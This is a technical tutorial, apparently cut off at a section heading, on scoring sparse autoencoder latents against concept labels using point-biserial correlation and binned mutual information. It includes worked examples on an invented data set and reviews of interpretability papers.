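# Scoring latent features against concept labels with point-biserial correlation and mutual information

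## What is scored, and what a match is meant to show

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. They often have several thousand internal quantities that a program has extracted from a network, and a set of inputs that people have sorted into categories. To find out which quantities go with which categories, they usually start by computing a score for every pairing and looking at the highest ones. Two common scores are the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between a number and a yes/no variable, and mutual information, which is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing the number reduces uncertainty about the category. Both take a few lines of code to compute, and most of the difficulty is in working out what can be concluded from a high score.

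### Latents and where they come from

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. In language models, a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, so its activation mostly doesn't stand for one thing a person could name. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for the recent interest in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that re-expresses the first network's activations as a list, usually a longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero.

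Write $x$ for the activations of one layer on one input. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and replaces every negative result with zero (the function ReLU):

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The list $f(x)$ is the sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

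Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ controlling the strength of the second penalty. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the $K$ largest entries. Each coordinate of the sparse code is called a latent, or feature. Its value on an input is its activation, and the latent fires when its activation is above zero.

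Real sparse autoencoders can be very large and very sparse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a given token (a word or piece of a word). In the largest autoencoder, about 65 percent of latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, so they could not be correlated with any label on that sample.

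A sparse autoencoder's loss has no term for concepts. Latent 2,317 represents whatever helped reconstruct the input sparsely, and its number is arbitrary. Peng and colleagues contrast this with concept bottleneck models, whose designers decide before training what each unit should stand for. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers have to find out after training what each latent means.

One way to describe a latent is to show a language model the texts that activate it most strongly and ask what they have in common. With labelled data, a researcher can instead start from a category of interest and look for the latents associated with it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) take this approach with image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using human annotations as a scalable substitute for human judgement.

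The aim is to name latents, not to build the best possible detector. For detection, a plain classifier on the original activations would usually be enough. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes/no tasks and found that adding sparse-autoencoder classifiers to a toolkit of standard ones slightly lowered performance, even under ordinary conditions with plenty of balanced data.

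### The table, and the data set used throughout

Scoring starts from a table with one row per input, one column per latent and one column for the label. The examples here use an invented data set to keep the numbers fixed and simple. It has 10,000 inputs, 4,096 latents and a label with five classes, A to E. The most important latent, called the main latent, fires on 80 percent of class D inputs and 2 percent of all other inputs, always at the value 2.0.

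| Class | Share | Inputs | Main latent at 2.0 | Main latent at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4,000 | 80 | 3,920 |
| B | 30% | 3,000 | 60 | 2,940 |
| C | 19% | 1,900 | 38 | 1,862 |
| D | 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| E | 1% | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 980 | 9,020 |

Five rates fully describe the main latent's relation to class D, and the later calculations use all of them. The base rate, the share of inputs that belong to D, is $p = 0.10$. The firing rate, the share of inputs on which the latent fires, is $q = 980/10{,}000 = 0.098$. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of inputs in D on which it fires, which is 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of inputs outside D on which it fires, $180/9{,}000 = 0.02$. Precision is the share of firings that fall on D, $800/980$, or about 0.82.

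### One label column becomes five

A correlation needs numbers, so the standard way to handle letter labels such as A to E is one-versus-rest coding, which replaces the label with one yes/no column per class. An input from class D gets a 1 in the D column and a 0 in the other four. Coding A to E as 1 to 5 would place D between C and E and three steps from A, even though the categories have no order. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) coded their categorical labels as one-versus-rest in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which gave them over 100 separate yes/no tasks.

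Mutual information could be computed against the full five-class label, but that would give only one score per latent, and a high score wouldn't show which class the latent is associated with. One-versus-rest labels give $4{,}096 \times 5 = 20{,}480$ scores for the invented data set, one for each pair of latent and class.

The "rest" can hide a latent's response to a small class. For class D, it contains 9,000 inputs, of which 4,000 come from A and only 100 from E. Suppose a latent behaved exactly like the main latent except that it also fired on every member of E. Its false-alarm rate for D would rise from 2.0 to 3.1 percent, and its score in the D column would fall slightly. Anyone reading only that column would take it for a D latent, when it responds to both D and E. Reading its scores across all five classes would catch this mistake.

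One latent can be the best match for two labels in real data. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, correlated each of 2,048 latents from a film recommender with each film genre, and found that the same latent ranked first for both Animation and Children. This case is harmless because the two genres overlap.

What a match means can also depend on which inputs serve as "no" examples, as Gurnee and colleagues show with a label for politicians. If every input is a person's name, a latent for political content in general will look like a politician latent. If the non-politicians are random tokens, a latent for people of any kind will look like a politician latent, because random tokens seldom concern people.

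### From many activations to one per input

A sparse autoencoder attached to a language model produces a set of activations at every token, and one attached to an image model may do so at every patch. But a label often applies to the whole text or image, so scoring a latent against it requires combining the latent's activations into one value per input. The common choices are the maximum, the mean, and "any firing", which is 1 if the latent fired anywhere in the input and 0 otherwise.

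The choice can change which latent wins. Take four short inputs of four tokens each, two in the class and two outside it, and three latents U, V and W (a toy case, separate from the main data set):

| Latent | Member 1 | Member 2 | Non-member 1 | Non-member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| V | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
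| W | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 9, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Pooling each cell to one number and correlating the result with membership gives this:

| Latent | Maximum | Mean | Any firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | **0.97** | 0.00 | undefined |
| V | 0.00 | **0.90** | 0.58 |
| W | 0.66 | 0.62 | **1.00** |

Each pooling rule ranks a different latent first. The maximum favors U, which spikes briefly on members and fires steadily at a low level elsewhere. U's mean is about the same for both groups, and "any firing" makes it a constant. The mean favors V, which fires steadily on members and has one stray spike outside them. "Any firing" favors W, which fires only on members but at widely varying strength, because that rule ignores strength.

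Published work uses all of these. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) averages each image filter over all positions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) records only whether each latent fired in a text sample, then computes mutual information between pairs of latents rather than between latents and labels. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) sums each latent over the $32 \times 32$ grid of positions in a fluid simulation and correlates the total with a single physical quantity for the whole field. When every input has the same number of positions, as in that simulation, the sum is a constant multiple of the mean, so both give the same correlation.

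When texts vary in length, the longer ones have larger sums and give a latent more chances to reach a high maximum or to fire at least once. A latent that fired on a random 1 percent of tokens would fire somewhere in about 10 percent of ten-token texts and about 99 percent of 500-token texts. If the texts in a class are longer than the rest, that latent will match the class under "any firing" because of length alone.

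Others use the activation at a single token position instead of pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token in their main experiments, so that all the relevant text came before it. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used the first step at which the model generates an answer. They report that averages and maxima over the whole answer were consistently worse for finding latents linked to step-by-step reasoning, and suspect that later tokens dilute the signal.

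A comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues shows how much the choice of pooling matters. When all classifiers used only the last token, the sparse-autoencoder classifiers beat the standard ones on 2.2 percent of data sets. That figure rose to 19.6 percent when the sparse-autoencoder classifiers took maxima over all tokens and the standard ones still used only the last. It fell to 8.7 percent when the standard ones could pool too, so much of the latents' apparent advantage had come from pooling.

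Pooling also permanently discards detail. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if each latent's activations are averaged over a French text, a latent for French nouns and a latent for French verbs both look like a latent for French. The invented data set is already pooled, so each input has one number per latent.

### Why these two scores come first

Neither score requires training. The network and the sparse autoencoder process the labelled inputs once, and the scores are then computed from the stored activations and labels. For the invented data set, correlating all 4,096 latents with all five class columns takes about 205 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop finishes in well under a second. The output is one number per latent-class pair, so a researcher can sort the pairs by score and inspect the highest.

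The alternative is to intervene on the network, which means changing a latent's activation and running the model again, separately for each latent. A screen that takes little compute can shorten the list first, so that this doesn't have to be done 4,096 times. He et al. rank latents by how much the mean activation differs between prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that don't, keep the top few, and then intervene on those one at a time. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes a similar filter, which uses the difference in standardised class means to select between 16 and 256 latents before a classifier is trained on them. The point-biserial correlation is essentially a rescaled version of this difference in means.

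Point-biserial correlation suits latents whose activation rises with the probability of the class. Klenitskiy and colleagues chose it because they expected no complicated nonlinear relationship between latents and genres and wanted the simple case. Mutual information also detects relationships of other shapes, such as a latent that fires weakly on one class and strongly on another, but it requires choosing how to group the activation values.

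### Earlier ways of matching units to labels

The idea is older than sparse autoencoders. What follows is history, although some of these measures are still in use.

Neuroscientists had long computed selectivity indices for single cells, and researchers on artificial networks borrowed them. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) collects the images that activate a neuron most and checks how far their class labels agree, giving more weight to the stronger activations. The index of Morcos and colleagues uses class averages:

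$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

$\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation across the other classes. The main latent averages 1.6 on D and 0.04 elsewhere, which gives $1.56/1.64 = 0.95$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

Morcos and colleagues noted a weakness in their class selectivity index, which would give a low score to a unit that carried a little information about every class. So they repeated their analyses with mutual information. Batch normalisation, a common method for stabilising training, lowered the class selectivity of units but raised their mutual information with the label. A unit can become more informative while becoming less selective for any one class, which is partly why people still compute both kinds of score.

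In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues matched units in image networks to labelled concepts at the level of pixels. They assembled a data set in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they kept the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent and measured the overlap with each concept's regions as intersection over union, which is the area in both divided by the area in either. A unit counted as a detector when this ratio exceeded 0.04. The same ratio over whole inputs instead of pixels would give the main latent $800/1{,}180 = 0.68$ for class D, but this isn't comparable with the pixel threshold. Like the two scores here, the method needed only a forward pass and no training. Bau and colleagues noted that a unit gets a poor score if it tracks a concept missing from the labels, a limitation of any label-based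 method.

One of their experiments bears on whether scoring single units makes sense. They rotated the 256 units of a layer at random, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The rotated layer carries exactly the same information, but it contained 80 percent fewer distinct concept detectors. If concepts aligned equally well with every direction, the rotation should have made no difference. In that network, at least, individual units were therefore worth examining one by one.

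The use of mutual information comes from research on training disentangled networks, whose latents each capture one factor of variation, such as the position or lighting of an object. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed the mutual information gap, and *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes how to compute it. The first step is to make a table of the mutual information between every latent and every known factor. For each factor, the second-highest value is then subtracted from the highest, and the difference is divided by the factor's entropy (its uncertainty before anything is known). The score is the average of these results over all factors. Using the gap instead of the maximum alone penalises a network that spreads one factor over several latents. The method in this report computes the same table, with class labels in place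 of factors.

Gurnee and colleagues then applied the approach to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, looking for the single neuron or handful of neurons that best predicts a property of the text. They list ranking by difference in class means and ranking by mutual information among the established ways to choose candidates. They used ranking only to select neurons, then trained a small classifier on those neurons and based their result on how well it performed on fresh data.

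Sparse autoencoders provided new latent features to score with these measures. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) still uses Pearson correlation to assign yes/no facial attributes to the latents of an image autoencoder, and a form of class selectivity for the filters of an image classifier.

### Three things a match can mean

People say that a latent "matches" a label, and the word covers at least three different claims.

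The weakest claim is covariation, meaning that the activation and the label vary together in these data. This is what the scores measure. It clearly holds for the main latent and class D, since 82 percent of the latent's firings fall on that class, which makes up only 10 percent of the inputs.

A stronger claim is that the latent represents the concept the label names. Suppose class D consists of pictures of ducks, most of them on water. A latent for water would fire on most of class D and seldom on the rest, and its row in the table could be identical to the main latent's. Klotz and colleagues point out that a latent may correlate with an attribute through confounding, co-occurrence or background cues without encoding the attribute. Telling ducks and water apart requires inputs that contain only one of them, like ducks on grass or water without ducks. To make this kind of distinction, Klotz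 and colleagues built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off with it.

A low score does not rule out representation either, because a latent that tracked the concept perfectly would still get a mediocre score if many of the labels were wrong.

The third claim is that the model uses the latent, so that changing its activation changes what the model does. Templeton and colleagues test this by intervention, separately from what the latent responds to. Klenitskiy and colleagues found latents that correlate with genres, but expect to control recommendations with them only "if" the latents also have a causal effect downstream. There is reason for this caution. Morcos and colleagues had found that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to how much a network depends on it, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020)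 later tested the causal role of selectivity by suppressing it during training. The table of latents and labels has no column for the model's output, so a score computed from it alone can't show whether the model uses a latent.

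## Computing the point-biserial correlation

Pearson's correlation between two variables is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. When one variable is a 0/1 label, this simplifies to the short point-biserial formula. Any function for Pearson's correlation gives the same value when applied to the activations and the 0/1 labels.

### Deriving the formula

Let $x$ be a latent's activation and $y$ the 0/1 label, with base rate $p$. The mean activation is $M_1$ for inputs with $y = 1$ and $M_0$ for inputs with $y = 0$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the activation over all inputs.

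Since $y$ is always 0 or 1, its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The product $xy$ equals $x$ for members and zero for everything else, so its mean is $pM_1$. The overall mean of $x$ is $pM_1 + (1-p)M_0$. The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y) = pM_1 - p\,[\,pM_1 + (1-p)M_0\,] = p(1-p)(M_1 - M_0)$$

Dividing by the two standard deviations, $s$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, gives

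$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026) prove the same identity in *smartcor*, a paper on software that picks a suitable correlation for each pair of variables. They point out that the identity is purely algebraic, so it holds for any distribution of $x$. Distributional assumptions matter only for confidence intervals and for claims about a wider population.

For the main latent and class D, $M_1 = 0.80 \times 2.0 = 1.6$ and $M_0 = 0.02 \times 2.0 = 0.04$. The activation is 2.0 on 9.8 percent of inputs and zero on the others, so $s = 2\sqrt{0.098 \times 0.902} = 0.595$. With $p = 0.10$, the square root is 0.3, and

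$$r = \frac{1.6 - 0.04}{0.595} \times 0.3 = 0.79$$

This latent has only two activation values, so $r$ is also the phi coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation between two yes/no variables. Phi equals $(\text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}) \times \sqrt{p(1-p)/(q(1-q))}$, using the rates from the first section. That gives $0.78 \times 0.3/0.297$, which is 0.79 again.

The $s$ in the formula is the population standard deviation, which divides by $n$. Many programs divide by $n-1$ by default, and using that version in the formula makes $r$ too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. Replacing $p(1-p)$, which is $n_1n_0/n^2$, with $n_1n_0/(n(n-1))$ corrects this, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of members and non-members. He and colleagues mistakenly combine the $n-1$ standard deviation with $n_1n_0/n^2$, and the last line of the proof by Harshvardhan and Ranjan drops the same factor.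 With 10,000 inputs, the error is in the fifth decimal place. On the four-input toy example from the first section, it would reduce latent U's correlation from 0.97 to 0.84.

### Reading the number

The score has no units and lies between −1 and 1. Its square is the share of the activation's variance that lies between the two groups rather than within them. For the main latent and class D, this share is 62 percent.

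A positive $r$ means that the latent is more active on the class than elsewhere, and a negative $r$ means that it is less active there. Negative scores from one-versus-rest labels need care, as the main latent's full set of scores shows:

| Class | Mean inside | Mean outside | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.26 | −0.17 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| D | 1.60 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
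| E | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The latent fires on exactly 2 percent of each of classes A, B, C and E. Their scores are all negative because each class is compared with "the rest", which includes class D, and the scores differ only because the classes differ in size. The score of −0.21 for class A therefore does not mean that the latent avoids that class.

Sparse latents can't produce large negative scores for a class like D, because their activations are never negative and are usually zero. A latent that fired as often overall as the main latent, but never on class D, would score only −0.11. Latents that switch off on a class will therefore appear far down a list sorted by absolute value.

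Coding the label as −1 and +1 does not change $r$, but swapping the codes of members and non-members flips its sign. Multiplying every activation by a positive constant, or adding a constant, also leaves $r$ unchanged, which is useful because latents differ widely in scale. For example, a second latent that fires at 20.0 on 20 percent of class D and 5 percent of the rest has a difference in means of 3.0, almost twice the main latent's 1.56. It would rank higher on a list sorted by difference in means, but its $r$ is 0.18.

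Latents that never fire have $s = 0$, so their correlations are undefined. NumPy sorts undefined values to the end of an ascending list, so reversing that list to rank the best matches first places these dead latents at the top.

### Testing whether r is zero

The usual test of whether a correlation differs from zero uses

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with Student's $t$ distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For a 0/1 label, this is the same as the ordinary two-sample $t$-test of whether the mean activation differs between members and non-members, in the version that assumes equal variances.

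The main latent's $t$ for class D is about 128, far too large to attribute to chance. But with 10,000 inputs, any correlation beyond about ±0.02 has a p-value under 0.05. A latent that fires on 11.8 percent of class D and 9.8 percent of everything else meets that threshold, though it would be useless for identifying class D. The main latent's correlation of −0.03 with class E also meets it, with a p-value of 0.008. On large samples, the size of $r$ is therefore far more informative than its p-value, even before any correction for testing thousands of pairs at once.

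For sparse latents, the p-value can be badly wrong. It assumes that activations are roughly normally distributed within each group, or that there is enough data for the group averages to be. Suppose a latent fires on only one of 10,000 inputs, and that input belongs to class E, which has 100 members. The latent's correlation with E is 0.10, $t$ is 10, and the p-value is around $10^{-23}$, but the probability that a single randomly placed firing lands in E is 0.01. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing $r$ each time would give a p-value of about 0.01. Another remedy is to score only latents that fire some minimum number of times.

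The test also assumes that the rows are independent. Passages from one document, or frames from one video, tend to have similar activations and labels, so 10,000 such rows provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

### Relations that r cannot see

The numerator of $r$ depends only on the means of the two groups. If the means are equal, $r$ is zero, even if the groups differ in other ways.

Suppose every input in a class has activation 1, and the other inputs have activation 0 or 2 equally often. The mean activation is 1 in both groups, so $r = 0$. Yet the activation fully determines the label, since an input is in the class exactly when its activation is 1. A screen that used only $r$ would rank this latent among the worst matches, while mutual information would give it the highest possible score.

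*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found something close to this in a Llama language model run on AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. For the neurons most relevant to a topic, each topic's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped hump, and the humps had different centers and overlapped only a little. Less relevant neurons showed more overlap. When several topics share a neuron in this way, the topic at the high end of its range gets a clearly positive correlation, the topic at the low end gets a clearly negative one, and a topic in the middle can get one near zero. Unlike these ordinary neurons, a sparse autoencoder's latent is zero on most inputs, which leaves less room for such an arrangement, though nothing in its training rules it out.

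The easiest safeguard is to plot a histogram of activations for members and non-members. Plotting all 20,480 pairs is impractical, but a researcher can plot the few dozen they mean to report, though this won't recover matches that were missed because their $r$ was too low.

### Extreme activations and what to do about them

One large value can also distort $r$. If the main latent's activation on a single input outside class D changes from 0 to 40, the difference in means hardly moves, from 1.560 to 1.556. But $s$ rises from 0.595 to 0.716, because it depends on squared values and this one input now accounts for 29 percent of the sum of squares. As a result, $r$ falls from 0.79 to 0.65. If the extreme value were instead on a silent member of class D, $r$ would still drop, to 0.67, even though activating on a member of the class should raise the score.

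Three transformations reduce this sensitivity. The first replaces each activation with 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't, which turns $r$ into phi. The second takes the logarithm of one plus the activation. The third replaces each activation with its rank among all inputs, with ties sharing their average rank, which turns $r$ into Spearman's correlation. Harshvardhan and Ranjan recommend Spearman's correlation when outliers or curved but steadily rising relations are a concern.

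The table compares all three on the main latent, on the same latent with the extreme value outside the class, and on two other latents, "graded" and "middle". The graded latent fires at 5.0 on 80 percent of class D and at 0.5 on half of everything else. The middle latent, described above, has activation 1 on members and 0 or 2 elsewhere, and here we use class D's base rate of 10 percent.

| Latent | Raw r | Fires or not | Logarithm | Ranks |
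|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Main, with one value of 40 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Graded | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

All three methods correct for the extreme value, but each has a drawback. Reducing activations to firing or not firing discards their strength, which was nearly all that separated class D from the rest for the graded latent. Ranks keep the order but lose the distances, so the tenfold gap between 0.5 and 5.0 counts no more than a slight one. The logarithm keeps some of the distance but makes the score depend on the latent's scale. If the graded latent's activations were all 100 times larger, its raw $r$ would be the same, but the logarithmic version would fall from 0.78 to 0.41. Dividing each latent's activations by their mean when it fires, before taking logarithms, avoids this.

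None of the three shows that the middle latent is a perfect predictor. Phi captures part of the relation, because the latent fires on all members and only half of the non-members.

How much the loss of strength matters depends partly on what one wants a latent to be. Klotz and colleagues deliberately reduce activations to firing or not firing before matching them to labels. In their view, a latent that uses different strengths for different concepts hasn't separated those concepts well enough, so it deserves a low score. They also report that their yes/no matching agreed better with the effects of controlled image edits than a method that kept the strengths. Their standard is reasonable for grading a sparse autoencoder, but it would discard the graded latent, which seems a mistake if one only wants to know which latents carry information about class D. Raw $r$ and phi are both quick to compute,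 and the histogram is worth checking for latents on which they disagree sharply.

### A latent for reasoning

He and colleagues used the point-biserial correlation to interpret one latent in the open language model Llama 3.1 8B. They had found the latent by comparing step-by-step prompts with direct-answer prompts and then intervening. They wanted to know whether it tracked the act of reasoning or the quality of the reasoning.

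They took 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and recorded the latent's highest activation over the first 20 steps of generating an answer. They then correlated this number with three yes/no variables. The last two columns of the table give the mean activation and standard deviation in each group:

| Yes/no variable | r | p-value | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt (no = direct prompt) | 0.14 | 0.006 | 0.10 ± 0.41 | 0.01 ± 0.13 |
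| Correct answer, step-by-step prompt | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.10 ± 0.40 | 0.12 ± 0.43 |
| Correct answer, direct prompt | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.13 |

He and colleagues conclude that the latent signals a reasoning mode and doesn't predict whether the answer will be right. They call the first correlation a strong association, which overstates it, since an $r$ of 0.14 means that the prompt accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in activation. The standard deviation under the step-by-step prompt is four times the mean, which suggests that the latent stayed at or near zero on most problems and was very active on a few. They had also selected the latent for responding to the prompt, so a positive correlation was to be expected.

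The evidence on correctness is also weaker than it looks. With 200 answers, a correlation must be at least about 0.14 in absolute value for its p-value to fall below 0.05, so a link to correctness as strong as the link to the prompt would have been barely detectable. For the step-by-step answers, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.12.

The p-value of 0.006 is consistent with a sample of 400 activations, one for each problem under each prompt. If so, the activations come in pairs, and a test on the difference within each pair would have suited the design better. Answer length may also affect the correlation. Direct answers on this benchmark averaged 17 tokens, and some ended after about three, while step-by-step answers averaged 234. A maximum over "the first 20 steps" therefore often covers fewer steps for direct answers, giving the latent fewer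 chances to reach a high value.

Length probably isn't the full explanation, though. He and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model restate the problem in a step-by-step format without calculating anything, and it activated the latent even less than the direct prompt did.

### Latents for film genres

Klenitskiy and colleagues used the score to screen latents, computing it for every pair of latent and label. Their main model, GPTRec, takes the list of films a user has watched and predicts the next one. They trained it only on viewing histories from the MovieLens-20M data set, without genre labels. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the output of the model's first layer.

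Each row of their table is one film in one user's history, and the labels are that film's genres. Activations and labels therefore refer to the same step, so no pooling is needed. A popular film has a row for every user who watched it, so a latent's score for a genre depends heavily on that genre's most popular films. They computed the scores on users held out from the training of both networks.

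For each pair, they computed three numbers: $r$; the AUROC, which is the probability that a random member of the genre has a higher activation than a random non-member; and the hit rate. They then took the latent with the highest $r$ for each of 19 genres. Some of the results:

| Genre | r | AUROC | Hit rate | Share of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 7% |
| Sci-Fi | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 18% |
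| Fantasy | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 14% |
| Action | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 31% |
| Mystery | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 10% |
| Drama | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 47% |
| Crime | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 20% |
| Mean of all 19 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 15% |

Horror has the highest correlation of the 19 and Crime the lowest. The rankings by $r$ and AUROC sometimes differ. For example, Fantasy has a higher $r$ than Mystery but a lower AUROC. Klenitskiy and colleagues trust $r$ more, for reasons related to rare classes.

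They set no cut-off above which a latent counts as interpretable. They plotted histograms instead and found that, for every genre, the share of films belonging to the matched genre rose with the activation, which supports their choice of $r$. The histograms also help to explain some of the lower scores. When the Action latent fires, the film is often an action film, but the latent doesn't fire for more than half of all action films. They suggest that it captures only part of a very broad genre. A middling $r$ can therefore come from a fairly precise latent that fires for only a fraction of its class.

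The same procedure on the layer's 64 original neurons gave a mean top correlation of 0.20, against 0.44 for the latents. With a second recommender, BERT4Rec, the means were 0.14 for neurons and 0.29 for latents, and on a music data set they were 0.16 and 0.32. The highest correlation was 0.88, between a latent and k-pop in the music data. For pop music, however, an original neuron had a much higher correlation than any latent.

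These comparisons somewhat favor the latents, because the best latent is chosen from 2,048 candidates and the best neuron from only 64. Original neurons can also take negative values, so a neuron that dropped sharply on horror films would be as informative as one that rose. If "maximum correlation" means the largest positive value, the comparison misses neurons that drop. These two effects could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, given its size and its presence in nearly every genre.

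To estimate what was achievable, Klenitskiy and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the genre labels, and its mean correlation was about 0.7. The layer contained the genre information, and the best single latents captured a good part of it even though they were learned without labels.

They also used the mean top correlation to measure overall interpretability and to help choose the autoencoder's settings, averaging five training runs per setting because the mean fluctuated. It was highest at a moderate sparsity penalty and stable for autoencoders with more than 256 latents. However, it is limited as a measure of the whole autoencoder because it depends on so few latents. Animation and Children share a top latent, as do Thriller and Mystery, so the average over 19 genres uses at most 17 of the 2,048 latents. It doesn't measure whether the other 99 percent are meaningful.

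## Computing mutual information from binned activations

The point-biserial correlation depends on only two averages, one inside a class and one outside it. Mutual information compares the whole distribution of activations inside the class with the distribution outside it. It is zero only when the activation and the label are independent, whereas dependent variables can have a Pearson correlation of zero. *Auditory Stimuli Coding by Postsynaptic Potential and Local Field Potential Features* calls mutual information the more reliable of the two for this reason. However, computing it requires estimating probabilities for a variable whose exact values may never repeat. This is usually done by grouping the activations into bins and counting, but a careless choice of bins can give a score of zero to the main latent, which is otherwise one of the best matches in the data.

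### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a label is the average uncertainty about it before anything else is known, in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The label for class D is "yes" 10% of the time and "no" 90% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. The entropy is lower because "no" is usually the right guess.

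Now suppose someone knows which bin the activation falls into. The label has its own entropy within each bin, and the average of these, weighted by the share of inputs in each bin, is the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction compares how often a bin and a label value occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Some software uses natural logarithms and returns mutual information in nats, which can be converted to bits by dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

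The procedure for one latent and one label is:

1. Choose the bins and replace every activation with the number of its bin.
2. Count the inputs in each combination of bin and label value. With $B$ bins and $K$ label values, this gives a table of $B \times K$ cells.
3. Divide each count by the number of inputs $N$ to get the joint shares. Add up the rows and columns to get the separate shares of each bin and each label value.
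4. For each cell that isn't empty, divide the joint share by the product of its two separate shares, take the logarithm to base 2, and multiply by the joint share. Empty cells contribute zero.
5. Add up the results.

*A toolbox for the fast information analysis* (Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues, 2009) describes the same procedure for brain recordings, where the label is the stimulus an animal saw and the activation is a neural response. The procedure is called the plug-in method because it plugs the observed shares into the formula in place of the true probabilities.

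The main latent has only two activation values, so two bins (zero and above zero) lose nothing:

| Cell | Inputs | Expected if unrelated | Ratio | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, in D | 800 | 98 | 8.16 | 0.2423 |
| Fires, not in D | 180 | 882 | 0.20 | −0.0413 |
| Silent, in D | 200 | 902 | 0.22 | −0.0435 |
| Silent, not in D | 8,820 | 8,118 | 1.09 | 0.1055 |

The sum is 0.26 bits. The sum can't be negative, although individual cells can. Knowing whether the latent fires removes a little over half of the 0.469 bits of uncertainty about class D, and no latent could remove more than the full 0.469 bits.

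With two bins there is a shortcut. Let $h(a)$ be the entropy of a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability $a$. Then

$$I = h(q) - p\,h(\text{hit rate}) - (1-p)\,h(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

For the main latent this is $0.463 - 0.1 \times 0.722 - 0.9 \times 0.141$, which is again 0.26. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, uses this formula to measure how well a latent's firing distinguishes two sets of texts, but gives each set a weight of one half. Equal weights suit that comparison because neither set consists of all the remaining texts. Using them for class D would give 0.54 bits, which would be correct only if the data set were balanced.

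### A score without a sign

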